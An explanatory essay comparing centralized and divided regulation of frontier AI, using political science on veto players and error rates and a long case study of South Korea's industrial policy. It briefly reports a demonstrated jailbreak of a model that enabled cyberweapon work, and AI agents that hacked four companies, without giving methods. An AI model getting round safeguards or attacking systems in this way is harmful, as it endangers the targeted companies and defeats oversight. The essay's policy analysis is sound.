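# Does Centralized State Capacity Make AI Governance Safer or More Brittle?

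## What do state capacity, centralization and brittleness mean?

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions through skilled staff, information, money and enforcement. Centralization means that one body or a few make the decisions, and few others can block or overrule them. People often confuse the two in arguments about powerful technologies. Some people argue that a government with a strong central regulator handles such technologies better than a democracy that splits authority among courts, states and agencies. Others argue that such a government is easier for industry to capture, notices its mistakes later and has more trouble correcting them.

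Artificial intelligence has made this a practical question, because governments now decide who may test, delay or block frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, developers may voluntarily give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, with the help of classified tests. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users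 by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026).

Other governments also have power over AI companies. The European Commission may open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 over AI agents that hacked four companies. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales, as Stanciuc reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, notes that China's government can veto any AI product its citizens use.

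### Two senses of a strong state

Michael Mann's *The autonomous power of the state* (1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions a state's elite can take "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups". Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Roman and Chinese emperors had almost unlimited despotic power but little infrastructural power, so they could have anyone at hand executed but had little control over people farther away. Mann called modern democracies "despotically weak" but "infrastructurally strong" because they can tax wages at source and enforce their will almost anywhere within a day, but their leaders cannot simply seize an opponent's property.

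State capacity means roughly the same thing as infrastructural power. Mann treated infrastructural and despotic power as separate dimensions, though he thought they affected each other in practice. A state with more reach makes more binding rules, so it is more likely to gain despotic power over individuals and marginal groups. He also thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had probably given up some reach in return for despotic power, and that neither mobilized its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. He made this point only in passing, in an essay where he is openly more tentative about industrial societies than agrarian ones. If he is right, concentrating authority can reduce state capacity.

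The political scientist Francis Fukuyama took up the infrastructural side in *What Is Governance?* (2013). He complained that scholars had built many measures of the institutions that check power but few of the institution that uses it. He defined governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not that government is democratic. He left democracy out of the definition so that researchers could test the common belief that democracy and good government support each other. He had made a similar point in *The American Interest* (2012) by contrasting Singapore with Zimbabwe, neither of which is democratic.

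Fukuyama proposed measuring state capacity by how much tax a state can raise and how well trained its officials are. He rejected outcomes such as literacy or test scores because families and neighborhoods affect those too. AI accident records have a similar problem, since a country without serious accidents may have an excellent regulator or may just have no frontier developers.

His second measure is bureaucratic autonomy. An agency has more of it when its political masters give it fewer and more general orders. Officials with too little autonomy are constrained by detailed rules, while those with too much can choose their own goals, as the militaries of Imperial Germany and Japan did before the two world wars. The best level lies in between, an idea related to Peter Evans's "embedded autonomy". That level rises with capacity, because skilled officials can make good use of freedom that corrupt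 or incompetent ones would abuse. Fukuyama therefore guessed that the United States should give its bureaucracy more discretion, while China and Nigeria should give theirs less.

Autonomy is different from centralization, though the two are easy to confuse. The US Forest Service of the early twentieth century, one of Fukuyama's examples, set much of its own agenda within a very divided government. A ruler with no rivals can micromanage every ministry, leaving them little autonomy.

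Washington Monthly (2013) summarized Fukuyama's critics as saying that he paid too much attention to governments and too little to governance by private actors. That objection has some merit for AI, because developers have the models and much of the expertise needed to test them. A government's capacity therefore depends partly on what it can learn from the firms it regulates.

### Who can say no

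The political scientist George Tsebelis offers the most useful measure of how concentrated authority is. In *Veto Players* (2002), he counts the individual or collective actors who must agree before a law can change. A constitution creates some of these veto players, such as the US president, House and Senate. Others are parties in a governing coalition. The broader term "veto point" covers any body that can stop a decision, including a court or a state government.

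Tsebelis's central concept is the winset of the status quo, the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to the current policy. Suppose that two bodies must agree on how many days of government testing an AI model needs before release, and that the current rule is zero. The first body wants 30 days, the second wants 10, and each prefers whatever is closer to its own ideal. The first therefore prefers anything under 60 days to zero, and the second anything under 20. The winset is the overlap, so any new rule will be under 20 days. If they settle on 15, the first body will then agree only to a longer period and the second only to a shorter one, so the winset is empty and the rule cannot change. If evidence later shows that testing needs 40 days, the rule will stay at 15 until the second body accepts that evidence too.

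A single body with the first one's views would have gone straight to 30 days and could move to 40, or back to zero, overnight. In Tsebelis's theory, therefore, countries with many veto players will have stable policies, while countries with one *may* have unstable ones. Change is hardest when there are many players with widely differing views and each is internally united.

Tsebelis declined to say whether stability is good. He argued that many veto players keep deficits high in a country used to high deficits, such as Italy, and low in a country used to low ones, such as Switzerland. A divided government preserves its existing policy, even when that policy is to have no rule at all. This matters a good deal for a new technology, which usually starts without rules.

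Some work on AI defines centralization more loosely. *Destined for Balance?* (Sun and Chen, 2025) compared eight countries and counted a government as more centralized if, among other things, its AI systems were less transparent. Researchers who use this definition can't test whether centralization makes AI systems less transparent, which is the same problem Fukuyama raised about democracy.

### Capacity and concentration in one table

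Governments fall into four kinds, depending on whether their capacity is high or low and whether authority is concentrated or dispersed. Assigning a country to one of them is a rough judgment about the country as a whole.

| | Authority divided | Authority concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| **High capacity** | United States | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| **Low capacity** | Nigeria | Zimbabwe |

State capacity and the concentration of power can vary separately. The United States and Nigeria are both federations with two-chamber legislatures, but Nigeria's government can carry out far less of what it decides. Singapore and Zimbabwe have each had one dominant party for decades, but their civil services are very different. Mann also classified states by capacity, but he paired it with despotic power instead of concentration, which put all the capitalist democracies in the same category. Tsebelis's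 count of veto players, the actors who must agree before policy can change, distinguishes among these democracies. The United Kingdom has one veto player and the United States has several.

The United Kingdom shares a cell in the table with Singapore, yet British voters regularly remove their government. Whether a state is a democracy or an autocracy is therefore a third variable, separate from capacity and concentration. A democracy can give one cabinet nearly all power until the next election, while ministries and provinces in an autocracy can obstruct each other.

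This is why "Singapore versus America" is a poor test. Singapore has fewer veto points than the United States, but it also has a civil service that usually ranks at or near the top of international comparisons, so the two countries differ in capacity even if a coarse table rates both as "high". They also differ in regime, and Singapore is a single city. If Singapore regulates AI well, we cannot tell from this comparison whether the reason is its skilled officials or its fewer veto points. Britain and America are a better pair for studying concentration, and Singapore and Zimbabwe are a better pair for studying capacity.

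These pairs treat each government as uniform, but Fukuyama stressed that capacity varies from agency to agency. Concentration also varies from decision to decision. A US licensing law for AI would have to pass both chambers of Congress, and Just Security, a law and policy forum, argues that courts would immediately frustrate a president who tried to impose licensing without plausible statutory backing. The export-control order against Anthropic needed only a letter, which puts the United States in the right-hand column for that decision. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department most likely relied on a power to impose a license requirement at once, without public comment, and he finds the legal basis at least plausible.

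### What "safer" means

To make AI safer, a government has to detect a danger, decide what to do about it, enforce the decision, and correct it if it turns out to be wrong. The US government went through all four steps in under three weeks with the June order.

Detection came from outside, according to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said a trusted partner (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The decision was made in one letter. Enforcement took hours and went too far, because an order about foreign nationals also cut off Americans. Correction came on June 30, when Anthropic said the government had lifted the restrictions, as Sobhan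 reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

Whether that was good regulation depends on the first step. If Sacks was right, the government stopped a serious danger within a day, but if Anthropic was right, it took two models away from the whole world for eighteen days for little benefit. Deciding and enforcing quickly makes a government safer only if its information is good.

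Capacity probably matters most for detecting and enforcing, and concentration for deciding. It is harder to say how concentration affects correcting, because a central authority that nobody can overrule can reverse its decisions quickly but may be the last to learn that it should.

### Brittleness and related terms

An arrangement is brittle if it works well while the center is right and fails badly, or for a long time, when the center is wrong. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) calls the opposite institutional resilience, meaning that an arrangement loses function gradually under stress because it has backups and no single point of failure. Rost's example is the software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. States choose their tools separately and several rival tools exist, so no single failure can compromise the whole country. The drawback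 is that no national body monitors how the tools perform.

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Error lock-in occurs when a mistaken policy persists after evidence against it exists, as the 15-day testing rule above did. That example had two veto players, so lock-in can also occur in less centralized governments.

Accountability is the duty of officials to explain their decisions to a body that can impose consequences. Rost takes three conditions for it from the political scientist Mark Bovens: the body can see what the officials did, make them justify it, and act on its verdict. The American framework for frontier models does poorly on the first condition, at least for the public. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August 2026 but had still not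 published it in mid-October.

### The two positions

The case for central authority is that it can act in time and hold every firm to one rule. A developer can release a model to millions of people in a day, while a legislature needs months to respond. When rules differ between jurisdictions, firms can look for the weakest. Some of this case appeals even to AI companies. Days before the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

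The case for divided authority is that it limits the damage of a wrong rule. If one state or agency makes a mistake, the others carry on, and their results help to reveal it. Divided authority also limits the damage when officials deliberately bend a rule. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a lab's revenue can extract concessions, first for safety and later over speech. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) objects that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. From the left, the Center for American Progress points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a new model and deny it to the other's. None of these three sources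 documents an actual case of such abuse involving model approvals.

Few writers in either camp deny that a government should be able to stop a dangerous model, and their main disagreement is over who should be able to stop the government, and how fast. The Center for American Progress also wants the executive to be able to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, provided that it discloses the restriction and that courts, and perhaps Congress, can overturn it. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns about both a state that is too strong for its society and one that is too weak, with a "narrow corridor" between them.

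## What kinds of error do central and divided regulators make?

A regulator that reviews AI models before release can approve a harmful model (a false approval) or block a safe and useful one (a false rejection). Making the same reviewer stricter reduces false approvals but increases false rejections. Adding reviewers can reduce both errors, depending on how many reviewers must agree and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

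### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of arranging fallible reviewers. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower bureau and then a higher bureau approve it. In a polyarchy, two firms review projects separately, and a project that one firm rejects can still go to the other. The paper is about bureaucratic and market economies, but its arithmetic applies to any organization that approves or rejects things.

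Suppose each of two reviewers approves a given project with probability *p*, independently of the other. A hierarchy approves the project with probability *p*². A polyarchy rejects it only if both reviewers do, so it approves with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². The difference is 2*p*(1 − *p*), the chance that the reviewers disagree. A polyarchy therefore approves more good projects and more bad ones.

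Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer approves a safe AI model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. The table shows the results of applying several rules to 1,000 models, 900 of which are safe.

| Who must approve | Chance a safe model passes | Chance an unsafe model passes | Safe models blocked | Unsafe models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.90 | 0.20 | 90 | 20 |
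| Both of two (hierarchy) | 0.81 | 0.04 | 171 | 4 |
| Either of two (polyarchy) | 0.99 | 0.36 | 9 | 36 |
| Any two of three | 0.97 | 0.10 | 25 | 10 |

The hierarchy and the polyarchy treat a model differently only when the two reviewers disagree about it. Here they disagree about 162 safe models and 32 unsafe ones. The hierarchy blocks them all and the polyarchy releases them all. Releasing them is worthwhile only if an unsafe model does less than about five times as much harm as a safe one does good. If half of the 1,000 models were unsafe, that limit would fall to about 0.6 times. The case for requiring both approvals gets stronger as the harm an unsafe model could do increases, so neither arrangement is better in general.

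Reviewers may also adapt to the system they work in. Sah and Stiglitz showed that reviewers in a polyarchy should be stricter, because some of the projects they see have already been rejected elsewhere and nobody will check their approvals. In one example where reviewers chose their own strictness, the polyarchy did better when most projects were bad, the opposite of what happens when strictness is fixed. But each firm in that model bears the losses from the projects it approves. A state or country that attracts an AI company has much less reason to be strict when most of the harm from the company's models falls elsewhere.

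The rule in the table's last row, which requires approval from any two of three reviewers, makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) studied such rules in general in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. A simple majority is best when reviewers are equally prone to both errors and an unscreened project would break even on average. As bad projects become more common or more costly, the committee should require more approvals. They pointed out that if reviews cost nothing, an organization could avoid errors altogether by adding reviewers.

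### When reviewers share a test

That result, like the table, assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes. If they all rely on the same test, they approve and reject the same models, and every row of the table goes back to 0.90 and 0.20. Even if the second reviewer in a hierarchy copies the first reviewer's decision only half the time, the chance that an unsafe model passes rises from 4% to 12%.

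Training people the same way has a similar effect. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) calculated that twelve evaluators whose biases are correlated at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators. Their random errors still average out, so the panel's verdicts are more consistent than one member's but almost as biased.

Using AI systems as the reviewers doesn't solve the problem. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking code. Repeated runs of one model made nearly identical errors. Among models that anyone can download, the correlation between different model families was about 0.6, where 1 would make two models equivalent to one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language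 Models*, found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so better reviewers may not be more independent.

A government could therefore require five agencies to approve every frontier model and gain very little. If all five consulted the National Security Agency's classified tests, for example, they would probably all miss any danger that those tests missed.

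### Two opposite kinds of fragmentation

People who call a regulatory system "fragmented" may mean either of two things. To put up a building, a developer may need separate approvals for zoning, fire safety and environmental impact, and any of these authorities can stop the project. If ten independent authorities must each consent, and each approves a good project 90% of the time, only 35% of good projects get built. A model released online faces the reverse situation, because a developer that finds one permissive jurisdiction can reach users almost everywhere. If each of ten jurisdictions would allow an unsafe model 20% of the time, the chance that at least one allows it is 89%. (These numbers are also illustrative.)

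Both systems divide authority, but the building system blocks too much and the online one lets too much through. Sah and Stiglitz showed that when any of several separate units can veto a project, the results are the same as in a hierarchy where every level must approve. The building system therefore behaves like a hierarchy, even though nobody is at the top of it.

One country can have both problems at once, since a new safety rule also needs approval, and Tsebelis's veto players can block good rules as well as bad ones. If developers can release models without permission until such a rule is adopted, falsely rejecting the rule results in false approvals of models. Assessing a regulatory system therefore requires knowing whether these bodies are blocking the technology or its regulation, as well as how many of them there are.

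### How long mistakes last

The comparison so far includes the number of mistakes but not how long they last. Suppose, again for illustration, that a central regulator errs in 10% of its decisions and takes eight years to reverse each error, while a divided system errs in 30% and takes two years. Each decision then leads to an average of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 years of bad policy under the central regulator and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 years under the divided system. The divided system does better although it errs three times as often. The central regulator would do better if it could reverse its errors in under six years.

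If a mistake does all its harm at once and nobody can undo it, how quickly a regulator reverses course doesn't matter. Only the chances of making the mistake, 10% and 30%, matter, and the central regulator does better. This is why warnings of catastrophe are so important to arguments for central control.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose a fraction *f* of errors are irreversible, and each of those does as much harm as *L* years of an ordinary mistake. With the numbers above, the central regulator does better if *L* is greater than (1 − *f*)/*f*. If one error in ten is irreversible, an irreversible error must do more harm than nine years of an ordinary mistake for the central regulator to do better. If one in a hundred is, the threshold is 99 years. Someone who thinks AI could cause a permanent disaster will easily believe that irreversible errors are that harmful, while someone who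 expects mostly biased hiring software and lost productivity probably won't.

False approvals are often harder to reverse than false rejections. A government that wrongly blocked a model can allow it later, although people lose its benefits in the meantime. But if a government wrongly approved a model and the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies. Tran (2026) argues in *Who Can Change Course?* that even when a government is willing to reverse a decision, evidence of the mistake must reach a body with the power to act on it, and a workable alternative must still exist.

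The center's 10% is an average over good and bad leaders. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, compared a society to a fortune invested by managers of varying ability. The expected return is the same with one manager or many, but actual returns are far more volatile with one. If 25 equally fallible managers act independently, the spread of results falls to a fifth. A centralized society may get a Lee Kuan Yew or an Idi Amin, Sah's examples, and one very bad ruler can do damage that outlasts several good ones. Bad leaders can also choose bad successors. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of appointed managers varies more over time when fewer people do the appointing.

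Defenders of central authority reply that a society with few important posts can fill them more carefully, as imperial China did with its examinations. Sah accepted that selecting officials by merit is better than selecting them by bribery, but he argued that candidates learn to prepare for the test and that nobody can fully foresee which abilities the next generation of officials will need. The second problem seems especially serious for AI, where the skills a regulator needs can change within a year or two.

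### Redundancy

The time example assumed that divided systems correct themselves faster. The political scientist Martin Landau gave a reason to expect this in his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He began with an airliner that landed safely with a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. He argued that administrative reformers were wrong to treat all duplication between agencies as waste.

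Landau drew part of his argument from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had proved that a system can be much more reliable than its components. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau as writing that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" yield "geometric increases in reliability". If independent checks each miss a fault one time in ten, two will both miss it one time in a hundred, and three will all miss it one time in a thousand.

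Landau also thought that duplication helps an organization discover that it is wrong. He saw a plan as an experiment that needs controls, so he recommended that governments pursue several separate, competing strategies at the same time. An organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its errors, according to the passage in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). The blog, which covers defense procurement, gives the example of rocket launches. The US Defense Department was paying over $400 million on average for a launch, and it took a rival supplier, SpaceX, to show that a launch to low orbit could cost under $100 million.

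The best objection is that backups are rarely independent. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) recounts how the guidance computer of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket shut down in 1996 after producing a number too large for it to handle. It passed control to an identical backup, which had shut down for the same reason within milliseconds. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which several units fail together because they share a design or face the same stress. Building the backups differently helps, but less than full independence would, partly because engineers with similar training tend to arrive at similar designs. AI agencies that hire from the same few laboratories probably have the same problem.

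An extra unit can also cause harm itself. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, where each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. Four engines are much less likely than two to all fail, but the chance that at least one explodes is higher. With these numbers, the chance of disaster is 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four. Similarly, each additional agency that holds a copy of an unreleased model is another place from which someone could steal it.

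The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this reasoning to guards at nuclear plants in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). More guards might share the same weakness, leave the work to each other, or encourage managers to take more risks. A simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of these three effects. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, the nuclear security expert Matthew Bunn replied that these effects only show the need to think carefully about the number of guards, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. That seems true of regulators too. A second agency is worth having if it has its own tests, its own staff and clear responsibility for its verdict.

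### Local knowledge

A central regulator may also err because it lacks the information it needs. Friedrich Hayek made this argument about economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). In Acemoglu's (2023) summary, facts about what people want and what firms can produce are scattered among millions of people, and no central authority can gather and process them all. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that the people who have it can't easily write it down. Markets avoid the problem through prices, which let people respond to a shortage without knowing its cause.

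Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI may weaken Hayek's case against central control. Powerful AI could turn tacit local knowledge into data that others can own and use, and process far more of that data at the center. Both changes would make central control more efficient than in Hayek's day.

Also, even if Hayek's diagnosis is correct, his solution fits AI safety poorly. The people who know most about a frontier model's dangers work for the company that built it, so a central regulator does face a knowledge problem. But no market price reliably reveals a dangerous capability, and the company may lose money by disclosing one. Leaving the decision to the people with the most knowledge would mean letting the developer decide.

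The political scientist James Scott extended the criticism of planning from markets to customs and crafts in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Officials simplify what they govern so that they can count and control it. German foresters, for instance, replaced mixed woodland with even rows of spruce. The first generation of trees grew very well, but later ones did badly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and variety that kept the soil healthy. This is brittleness in the sense used here. The delay matters because the planners appeared to be right for decades. Scott thought that such schemes became disasters mainly when an authoritarian state imposed them on a society too weak to resist.

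Scott's cases are mostly failures, but central record-keeping has also had great successes. Scott himself acknowledged that reports from many hospitals helped the US Centers for Disease Control identify AIDS and Legionnaires' disease. A doctor who sees one strange case can't tell that it belongs to an epidemic. The same may be true of AI incidents. A company or a state might dismiss an incident as a glitch when a national agency would recognize it as part of a pattern. This is an argument for collecting information centrally, but a government can do that without giving a central agency sole power to decide.

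### Policy experiments and races to the bottom

Federations can combine local knowledge with Landau's experiments. Justice Louis Brandeis made the classic argument for this in his dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), a case about an Oklahoma law that required a license to sell ice. He wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". If a policy works, other states copy it, and if it fails, the harm is limited to one state. Some people now defend US state AI laws on these grounds. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) also draws on federalism and the separation of powers to propose a system of AI governance with several centers of authority.

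The economist Susan Rose-Ackerman pointed out in 1980 that states may experiment too little. A state that tries a new policy takes the risk that it will fail, while other states can wait and copy the policies that succeed. The experiments may also be poor. States differ in many ways besides their laws, so it can be hard to tell whether a law caused a good result, and a rule meant to prevent rare accidents may go years without producing any evidence.

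Critics of federalism worry more about a race to the bottom, in which states weaken their rules to attract business. Suppose one state's strict rule prevents $10 million of harm, only $3 million of it inside the state, and drives $5 million of business to neighboring states. The state gains $2 million by dropping the rule, but the country loses $10 million, because the business only moves between states. Every state faces the same choice, so all may end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together.

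The legal scholar Richard Revesz objected in 1992 that this outcome is far from inevitable. A state's residents suffer from pollution and benefit from jobs, so they have reason to keep rules that do more good than harm, and a state that can't compete through lax rules may compete through low taxes instead. Competition can even raise standards. When California set strict limits on car emissions, manufacturers had reason to build cleaner cars for other states too, because they didn't want to lose such a large market.

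Revesz's argument is weakest when the harm crosses state borders, and he accepted that such cases may call for national rules. If a state lets its police use a faulty face-recognition system, people in that state suffer most of the harm, and other states can learn from it. But letting a developer publish a model that helps people build weapons puts the rest of the country at risk, so Brandeis's condition isn't met.

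## What do the developmental states show about strong central bureaucracies?

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are the best-known successes of strong central bureaucracies. All three were poor in the early 1950s but were exporting advanced manufactured goods by the 1980s. Scholars call them developmental states because each had a professional civil service that steered investment to speed up industrialization. Each combined high state capacity with concentrated authority, so their success alone doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

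### How the bureaucracies worked

The political scientist Chalmers Johnson began this line of research with *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), a history of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry. Johnson contrasted Japan with both Soviet-style planning and the "regulatory state" of Britain and America, as Haggard (2015) explains in *The developmental state is dead*. A regulatory state sets the rules of competition and lets firms decide what to make. Japan's ministry had its own views about what the country should make, first steel and ships, then cars and computers. It hired top graduates through hard examinations and controlled firms' access to foreign currency and technology. In Johnson's account, bureaucrats held the real power, although politicians were formally in charge.

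Even so, the ministry didn't always get its way. In 1963 it proposed a law that would have given it more power to arrange mergers in industries such as cars, where it wanted a few large producers. Banks and industrialists objected, and parliament didn't pass the bill. Honda, until then a motorcycle company, started selling cars that year and later became one of the world's largest carmakers. Japan probably avoided a serious mistake because people outside the ministry could block its plans.

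Many governments subsidized industry in the same decades, mostly with worse results. Alice Amsden argued in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) that Korea did better because it attached conditions to its subsidies. She wrote that the states of Korea, Japan and Taiwan had "the power to discipline big business" (quoted in Chibber 1999, *Building a Developmental State*). Korean firms that performed well could expect more cheap credit, while those that ignored the government's plans might face a tax audit, lose their bank loans or even have their electricity cut off.

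The Korean government usually measured performance by exports. Subsidies could make a bad product cheap, but foreign buyers had no reason to please Korean officials, so their orders were fairly independent evidence of quality and gave the government a check on its own biases.

Robert Wade's *Governing the Market* (1990) describes a similar system in Taiwan. Wade distinguished between a government that follows the market, by helping firms do what they would have done anyway, and one that leads it, by getting firms to make investments they would otherwise have avoided. Taiwan's government did both. Large state-owned companies in industries such as steel and petrochemicals supplied many small private exporters. The government protected some local producers from imports, but could let imports in if those producers' prices rose too far above world levels. In the 1970s, when private investors were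 wary of semiconductors, a public laboratory licensed chip technology from the American company RCA and later spun off a manufacturer.

In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), Peter Evans tried to explain why other states failed at the same kind of work. He argued that a bureaucracy needs to be close enough to industry to learn from it and independent enough to refuse its demands. Korea had both, and Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko had neither, since its officials treated their posts as a source of private income. Evans placed India and Brazil in between. India's civil servants were able and well selected, but they kept their distance from industry and often distrusted it. Brazil had some excellent agencies, such as its development bank, but each new president filled others with political appointees.

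### Capacity or concentration?

Few people could overrule Mobutu, so Zaire was at least as centralized as Korea. They differed mainly in capacity. Evans and James Rauch (1999) found a similar pattern in *Bureaucracy and Growth*, which scored the civil services of 35 developing countries on merit-based hiring and predictable careers. Countries with higher scores grew faster between 1970 and 1990, after allowing for differences in initial income and education.

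The best evidence for concentrating authority comes from Korea's history. Under Syngman Rhee, who governed until 1960, American officials, the finance ministry, the central bank and the legislature shared control of economic policy. According to Chibber, even the annual budget required wrangling among them, and policy often deadlocked. General Park Chung Hee took power in a coup in 1961, nationalized the banks and created an Economic Planning Board to coordinate the ministries, and growth then accelerated.

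But Park also changed how the government dealt with businessmen. Rhee had used government money and licenses to buy their loyalty, and they found it easier to seek favors than to build factories. Park made them invest in return for help, so Korea gained capacity at the same time as it concentrated authority.

Chibber also thinks other scholars exaggerate Park's power over business. Park could punish a single disobedient firm, but there is little reason to believe he could have forced all of Korean business into an export strategy it disliked. Firms joined willingly because partnerships with Japanese companies gave them access to foreign markets. On this view, Korea's government was good at disciplining firms that already shared its general aim.

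### The heavy and chemical industry drive

In January 1973, a few months after giving himself near-dictatorial powers, Park announced a drive to build up heavy industry, which became the hardest test of this system. His motives were partly military, as Nathan Lane (2025) recounts in *Manufacturing Revolutions*. The United States was reducing its commitment to defend its Asian allies, North Korea was well armed, and the South's first attempts to make weapons had failed because of poor materials.

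The government chose six sectors: steel, nonferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. It borrowed parts of the plan from Japan, whose experience Lane calls "less a metaphor than a blueprint". Lane found no sign that lobbying by heavy industry had decided the choice.

In 1969 the World Bank blocked an early plan for a steel mill in Korea after concluding that the country "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel", meaning that other countries could make it at a lower relative cost. Korea then built a mill with Japanese money, and it became one of the most efficient in the world. The World Bank's decision was a false rejection, but Korea escaped its effects because international lending was a polyarchy, in which one lender could fund a project that another had rejected.

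The main tool of the drive was credit. About half of all domestic lending consisted of subsidized "policy loans", which had longer repayment periods than ordinary loans and interest rates about five percentage points lower. Firms in strategic industries could also choose among several tax breaks, including a five-year tax holiday, and import equipment and materials at greatly reduced duties. The government built nine industrial complexes for them, mostly in previously remote, rural areas, according to Kim, Lee and Shin (2021) in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*.

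Park publicly set targets of $10 billion in annual exports by the early 1980s, with more than half to come from heavy industry. Korea passed the heavy-industry target by 1983, four years after the drive had ended. Export results were hard to fake but slow to arrive, so Park's officials had to lend for years before they knew whether the new industries could compete.

The drive ended abruptly in October 1979, when the head of Park's own intelligence agency shot him dead. The next military government removed the special interest rates, evened out the tax rates and pushed firms with too much capacity to merge. In April 1979 Park had already accepted a stabilization plan from the Economic Planning Board that slowed investment in heavy industry. Skilled officials could therefore persuade him to change course, but no legislature or court could force him to.

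### What the drive achieved

Lane measured the results by comparing targeted and untargeted manufacturing industries from 1967 to 1986. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed similar paths without the policy, which is more plausible because they grew at similar rates before 1973. The table shows Lane's estimates of how much the targeted industries changed relative to the others. The second column uses 278 narrowly defined industries. The third uses 88 broader ones, with percentages calculated from Lane's coefficients by the same formula.

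| Outcome | Narrow industries | Broad industries |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +128% | +77% |
| Employment | +64% | +31% (not statistically significant) |
| Output per worker | +17% | +17% |
| Prices | −10% | −11% |

The targeted industries also became about 11 percentage points more likely to have a comparative advantage in world markets. That could have happened anyway as Korea grew richer, so Lane compared them with the same industries in other countries, and the estimated gain was similar. Investment in untargeted industries didn't fall, and those that bought a lot from the targeted industries grew faster and had lower prices, though their prices had started to converge before 1973. Suppliers to the targeted industries gained little.

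These effects lasted after the subsidies stopped, and some became clear only in the 1980s. Someone judging the drive in 1979 would have seen most of its costs but only some of its benefits. A firm that had received the average credit subsidy had 8.6% higher annual sales growth from 1982 to 2009 than a comparable firm without one, according to *South Korea's Industrial Policy*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

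The size of the estimates depends on the data and methods. An earlier version of Lane's study, which VoxDev's *Manufacturing revolutions* (2017) summarizes, put the rise in output at about 80% and found that suppliers to the targeted industries had shrunk.

Lane didn't measure what the drive cost or whether it made Korea richer overall. The study also can't test the effect of centralized government, because the targeted and untargeted industries had the same government. It gives good evidence that this policy helped these industries, but doesn't show whether a more divided government with equally good officials could have done as well.

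### Good industries, badly chosen plants

Kim and colleagues used records from individual plants to compare targeted industries in the three provinces that received industrial complexes with untargeted industries elsewhere. Output and output per worker again grew much faster in the targeted group. Its average plant also began to produce more from a given amount of labor and capital, but that gain disappeared when the researchers combined the plants in each industry and region.

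It disappeared because labor and capital had gone to the wrong plants. Suppose another million won of capital would earn 20% a year in one plant and 5% in another. Moving a million won from the second to the first would raise total output without new investment. Kim and colleagues found that such gaps in returns grew in the targeted group and shrank elsewhere. They calculated that the targeted group's productivity would have been about 40% higher in 1980 if its misallocation had not worsened relative to the rest.

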